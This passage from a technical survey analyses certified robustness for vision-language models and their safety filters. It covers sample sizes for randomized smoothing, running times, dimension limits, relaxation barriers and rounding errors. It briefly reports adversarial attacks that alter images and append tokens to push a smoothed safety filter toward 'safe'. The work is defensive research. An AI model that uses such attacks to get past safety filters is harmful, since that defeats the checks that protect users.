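and no test can manage with fewer in the worst case. Learning a distribution to the same accuracy takes about n/ε² samples. For a total variation distance of 0.05, and leaving out the constants, this gives:

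| Possible outputs | Samples to tell "identical" from "far apart" | Samples to learn a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 220,000 | 100 million |
| 10⁵⁰⁰ (100-token replies) | 5 × 10³³⁴ | 10⁵⁰² |

The difficulty arises because their test relies on repeated replies. A reply that occurs X times for the original photograph and Y times for the changed one adds ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y) to a total, and a large total means that the distributions differ. A reply that occurs only once across both photographs adds zero. One that occurs twice for one photograph and never for the other adds 1, and one that occurs once for each subtracts 1. If all the replies are worded differently, the total is zero, whether the change had no effect or changed every reply.

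A small change to the input usually shifts the distribution of replies slightly, so a useful test has to tell a small shift from a large one, whereas this test only tells no shift from a large one. Chan and colleagues note that the more useful test takes about n/log n samples for a fixed ε, almost as many as the n possible outputs.

These are worst-case figures for someone who sees only the replies. Sorting the replies into a few categories makes n small, and with access to the model's probabilities the estimate takes little computation, as in the method of Price and colleagues. But each estimate covers a single changed photograph, and a budget of 8/255 per colour value allows about 10¹⁸⁵²¹⁷ different changed photographs.

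The main obstacle is the number of photographs to test, not statistical confidence. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives a test whose sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the chance of an error. To make even one error unlikely across all those photographs, δ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸⁵²²⁰. With two categories of reply and a total variation distance of 0.05, each test would then need roughly 170 million replies, again leaving out the constant. Testing one photograph this way would take a lot of computation but is possible, whereas nobody can run the 10¹⁸⁵²¹⁷ tests needed to cover them all.

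A certificate covers every permitted photograph with one theorem instead of separate checks. The total variation, KL and Rényi bounds for a smoothed model can be computed without sampling any replies from the model, as can Lipschitz and interval bounds. Sampling is necessary only for bounds that depend on the model's behavior on the original photograph, such as the event bound and Cohen's radius.

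### How the certified radius grows with the number of samples

Suppose all n sampled replies to noisy copies of the photograph are harmless. If the true probability of a harmless reply is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. Any p for which pⁿ is below the permitted error α can be ruled out, so with confidence 1 − α the true p is at least α^(1/n). Putting this into Cohen's formula gives the largest radius that n samples can certify:

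R = σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The same samples also limit the rate of harmful replies after an attack. The table uses σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and assumes that the oracle makes no mistakes:

| Samples, all harmless | Certified radius | Harmful replies after an attack of size σ, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 0.04% |

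The radius grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples n, because the tail of the bell curve shrinks so fast. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds less to the radius than the one before. Covering the common image perturbation budget of 8/255, an ℓ₂ distance of 12.2, would take more than 10¹³¹ samples at this noise level. Fewer than ten samples cannot certify anything, because even ten unanimous replies put p only just above one half.

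Larger samples tighten the limit on harmful replies much faster than they lengthen the radius. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 samples lengthens the radius by about a third but lowers the worst-case rate of harmful replies from 1.4% to 0.04%. A developer who cares about rare harms therefore has more reason to draw a large sample than one who only wants the majority label to stay the same.

When the replies are not unanimous, extra samples soon add little to the certified radius. If 90% of the replies are harmless, unlimited sampling would certify a radius of 0.64. A hundred samples typically certify about 0.4, a thousand about 0.56 and ten thousand about 0.61.

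Seferis and colleagues derive an approximate law for the average radius over many inputs. It says that n samples give a fraction

1 − 1.64·z/√n

of the radius that unlimited samples would give, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The law predicts that 100 samples give 49% of the radius at 10,000 samples, and the unanimous formula gives 47%. In their experiments with LLaVA, the figure was about 50%. The two formulas disagree for larger samples. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 adds only 5% by the approximate law but 36% by the unanimous formula, because the approximation assumes that p stays some distance below 1.

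Using fewer samples lowers certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a correct result and at least a given certified radius. Seferis and colleagues lost about 15% of their certified accuracy when they used 80 to 100 samples instead of 10,000.

### Running times

The published times come from different models and different graphics cards, so they show orders of magnitude and not which method is faster.

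| System | Hardware | Noisy copies | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, thumbnail classifier | One RTX 2080 Ti | 100,000 | 15 s |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet classifier | Not stated separately | 100,000 | 110 s |
| Kumar and Goldstein, center smoothing | One RTX 2080 Ti | From about 10,000 to over 1,000,000 | 1–3 min |
| Seferis and colleagues, LLaVA 1.6 | Four A100 (40 GB) | Up to about 50 | 1.6 s |
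| Same | Same | 100 | 2.8 s |
| Same | Same | 1,000 | About 38 s |
| Delattre and colleagues, image noise only | One H100 | 10,000 | About 156 s |
| Delattre and colleagues, image and text noise | One H100 | 10,000 | About 500 s |

Center smoothing took little computation in Kumar and Goldstein's experiments because they used small models. For a language model, comparing the outputs would add to the computation. Finding the most typical of 10,000 replies requires about 50 million pairwise distances, which is manageable if each distance compares two stored embeddings, but not if a second language model has to process every pair.

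LLaVA processes 50 noisy copies as quickly as one because the copies are independent and the graphics cards can run them in parallel. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Seferis and colleagues point out that a commercial service already fills its cards with requests from different users, so copies made for one parent would displace other users' requests. Beyond 100 copies, the cards are full and the time rises at least in proportion to the number of copies. At that rate, 10,000 replies would take more than six minutes.

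Delattre and colleagues' hybrid system spends almost all of its time running the safety filter. The calculations for the certificate itself take less than a second. The joint method is slower than image noise alone because it finds a separate image radius for each of several text budgets. It takes 500 seconds per image-text pair, so one H100 could certify about 170 pairs a day. A faster version takes 44 seconds per pair, but it lowers the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

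Giving an answer can take much less computation than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet picture by a vote among 100 noisy copies, with 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. The system abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. A generator that replies to one noisy copy of a photograph needs even less computation, since it runs the model once and the sample-free bounds apply to every photograph. A certificate based on sampled behaviour has to be recomputed for each new photograph.

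### Using fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to decide in advance which radius is needed. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the share of harmless replies must exceed 84.1%, and 40 replies that are all harmless establish this with 99.9% confidence. A radius of 1.0 takes 301 such replies, and 1.5 takes 5,114. If a radius of 0.5 is enough, drawing 10,000 copies for every input is mostly unnecessary.

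If the program checked the result after every reply and stopped once it looked good enough, the total error would exceed α, because each check is another chance for an unrepresentative sample to give a wrong result. The program can instead divide the permitted error between two stages. With 0.05% for each, 44 unanimous replies certify a radius of 0.5 in the first stage, and only inputs that fail it go on to a larger second batch. A confidence sequence lets the program stop at any time, because all its intervals are correct simultaneously with the chosen confidence.

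Seferis and colleagues cite earlier work on sampling adaptively until the required radius is either reached or shown to be unreachable. They also use their own law to predict when certification will fail, so that they can stop early. For the request that LLaVA mostly complied with, this prediction took only a handful of samples. Delattre and colleagues leave early stopping and adaptive sampling for future work, so certification could probably take less than their 500 seconds.

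### Why a certificate may be too pessimistic

Part of the looseness comes from sampling. More computation reduces this error, at the slow rate shown above.

More computation cannot make up for not knowing how the model works. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method can certify a larger radius than theirs from the label probabilities alone, and Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent for text noise. The bound is exact for some models. For a two-label classifier with a flat boundary, Cohen and colleagues show that the radius equals the true distance to the boundary, apart from sampling error.

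For other models, proving an additional property can tighten the bound. Suppose a safety filter gives each input a danger score between 0 and 1, and the average score over noisy copies of a harmful photograph is 0.90. With ε = σ = 0.5, we know from the noise argument alone only that an attack cannot lower the average below 0.61. If a separate proof shows that the score changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant of 0.2), the average cannot fall below 0.80. Both Chen and colleagues and Delattre and colleagues suggest adding Lipschitz information, which again raises the problem of proving a small constant for a large model.

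Real attacks may also fall short of the worst that the model allows. Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 image-text pairs, alternately adjusting the appended tokens and the image so that the smoothed filter would answer "safe" as often as possible:

| Size of the attack | "Safe" answers |
|---|---|
| Certified text and image budgets | 74% |
| Image change 1.5 times as large | 75% |
| Image change 3 times as large | 77% |
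| Two more tokens | 76% |
| Four more tokens | 90% |

To break the certificate, an attack within the certified budgets would have to push this figure above 99.995%. (At one point, Delattre and colleagues define the percentage as the share of trials in which the attack crossed the threshold. That would mean that most of the certificates failed, which contradicts their conclusion, so the figures are presumably average probabilities.)

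Under attack, the filter still labeled about 26% of noisy copies "unsafe", over 5,000 times the guaranteed minimum of 0.0046%. The experiment is too limited to show whether the certificate is extremely loose. The attack ran for only 20 rounds, and an average over 20 pairs can obscure one that came close to failing. The figures also omit the rate without an attack, so it is unclear how much effect the attack had.

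A successful attack would have been more informative, because it would have put an upper limit on the true safe radius. Randomness also makes attacks harder, since the result of a small edit is noisy and the attacker can't easily tell whether the edit helped. Chen and colleagues found that their attack failed more than 60% of the time against randomized detectors even with 20 appended tokens, which is enough text to turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

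### Small changes to every pixel

Certificates are loose in another way for ℓ∞ budgets, which let an attacker change every colour value slightly. If each of d values may move by η, the ℓ₂ distance can reach η√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ₂ radius divided by √d. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 unanimous replies, the ℓ∞ radius is about seven brightness steps for a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture but only one step for a 224 by 224 photograph.

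Non-Gaussian noise would not solve the problem. Suppose the attacker brightens every value in the photograph by 8/255. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 hides this change in any single value. But in the average of all 150,528 values, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0013, and the attacker's shift is 24 times as large. A model that computes this average can tell the two photographs apart almost perfectly. To hide the shift, the noise's standard deviation must grow in proportion to √d.

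Three papers from 2020 show how the input dimension d limits randomized smoothing. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of independent noise, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2, which gives 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, but with noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct label. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies how large the biggest noise value must be to guarantee a limit on all Rényi divergences at once. For both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ changes, Gaussian noise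 needs at most about √(log d) times the theoretical minimum, which is a factor of about 3.5 for a full-sized photograph, ignoring constants.

The limit is less severe when a larger picture contains no more information. Suppose someone enlarges a 56 by 56 picture to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a block of 16. A model can average each block, which reduces the noise to a quarter, so it can tolerate four times as much noise. The certified ℓ₂ radius and √d both become four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues made this point about ℓ₂ changes in response to the worry that smoothing works less well at high resolution. Averaging doesn't help with a medicine label whose final zero is only a few pixels wide, because it would blur the zero.

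*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a 2021 result that limits even the ℓ₂ radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any resolution. The limit shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

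*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two ways around the dimension limit. The first reduces the number of values before adding noise. For example, averaging each block of 16 pixels lowers the ℓ₂ size of an 8/255 attack from 12.2 to 3.0. At σ = 0.5 that is still 6.1σ, while 10,000 samples can certify only 3.2σ. The second, double sampling, also measures the model's answers under another kind of noise. The proof can then use more than one probability, so the limit no longer applies in the same form.

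### Relaxations that no solver can tighten

Interval methods and linear relaxations don't depend on noise, but they have a limit of their own. Consider a small network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

for an input between −1 and 1. The output is always 0. If x is positive, the first term equals x and the second is 0, and if x is negative, the second term equals −x and the first is 0.

The tightest linear relaxation of a single ReLU is a triangle, which at x = 0 allows any value from 0 to 0.5. With a separate triangle for each neuron, the first neuron could output 0.5 while the second outputs 0, so the relaxation can prove only that y lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

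A better solver can't improve this result, because 0.5 is possible in the relaxed problem. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses neurons one at a time, however much computing power is available.

One way past the barrier is to enclose several neurons together. In this example, a joint enclosure would include the fact that the two ReLU values always differ by exactly x, which gives the correct answer of 0. The other is to split the problem into cases, here at x = 0. Both take a lot of computation when a network has thousands of undecided neurons.

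### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the single-precision format common in machine learning, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. A certificate that guarantees an output of at least 1 would be correct in exact arithmetic but wrong for the actual program. Errors this large are rare in practice, but much smaller ones can invalidate a certificate that holds by a narrow margin. To account for rounding, a verifier must round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It must also allow for the order in which the graphics card adds numbers, which can change the result.

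Rounding can also affect randomized smoothing in a less obvious way. Suppose, to exaggerate the effect, that a program generates noise with only two decimal places. The third decimal of a noisy colour value is then always 0 if the original value was 0.500, and always 3 if an attacker changed it to 0.503. A model that uses this digit can detect the attack every time, even though the two noisy photographs should be hard to tell apart according to the Gaussian proof. Real programs keep many more digits, and an ordinary model is unlikely to use the last ones, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for any model.

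A developer can prevent this by drawing the noise in whole brightness steps, with the probabilities of a rounded Gaussian. The original and changed photographs also use whole steps, so both can produce exactly the same noisy values. Rounding the sum of a photograph and its Gaussian noise can't weaken the guarantee, by the data-processing inequality.

Delattre and colleagues find the threshold T and the certified radius (the largest certified image change) by repeatedly halving a range that contains the answer. Fourteen halvings of a range from 0.1 to 10 find the radius to within 0.001. They always keep the lower end, so stopping early makes the certified radius slightly too small but never too large. This guarantee assumes that the computer evaluates the Gaussian probabilities exactly at each step. A fully rigorous version would have to round those down too.
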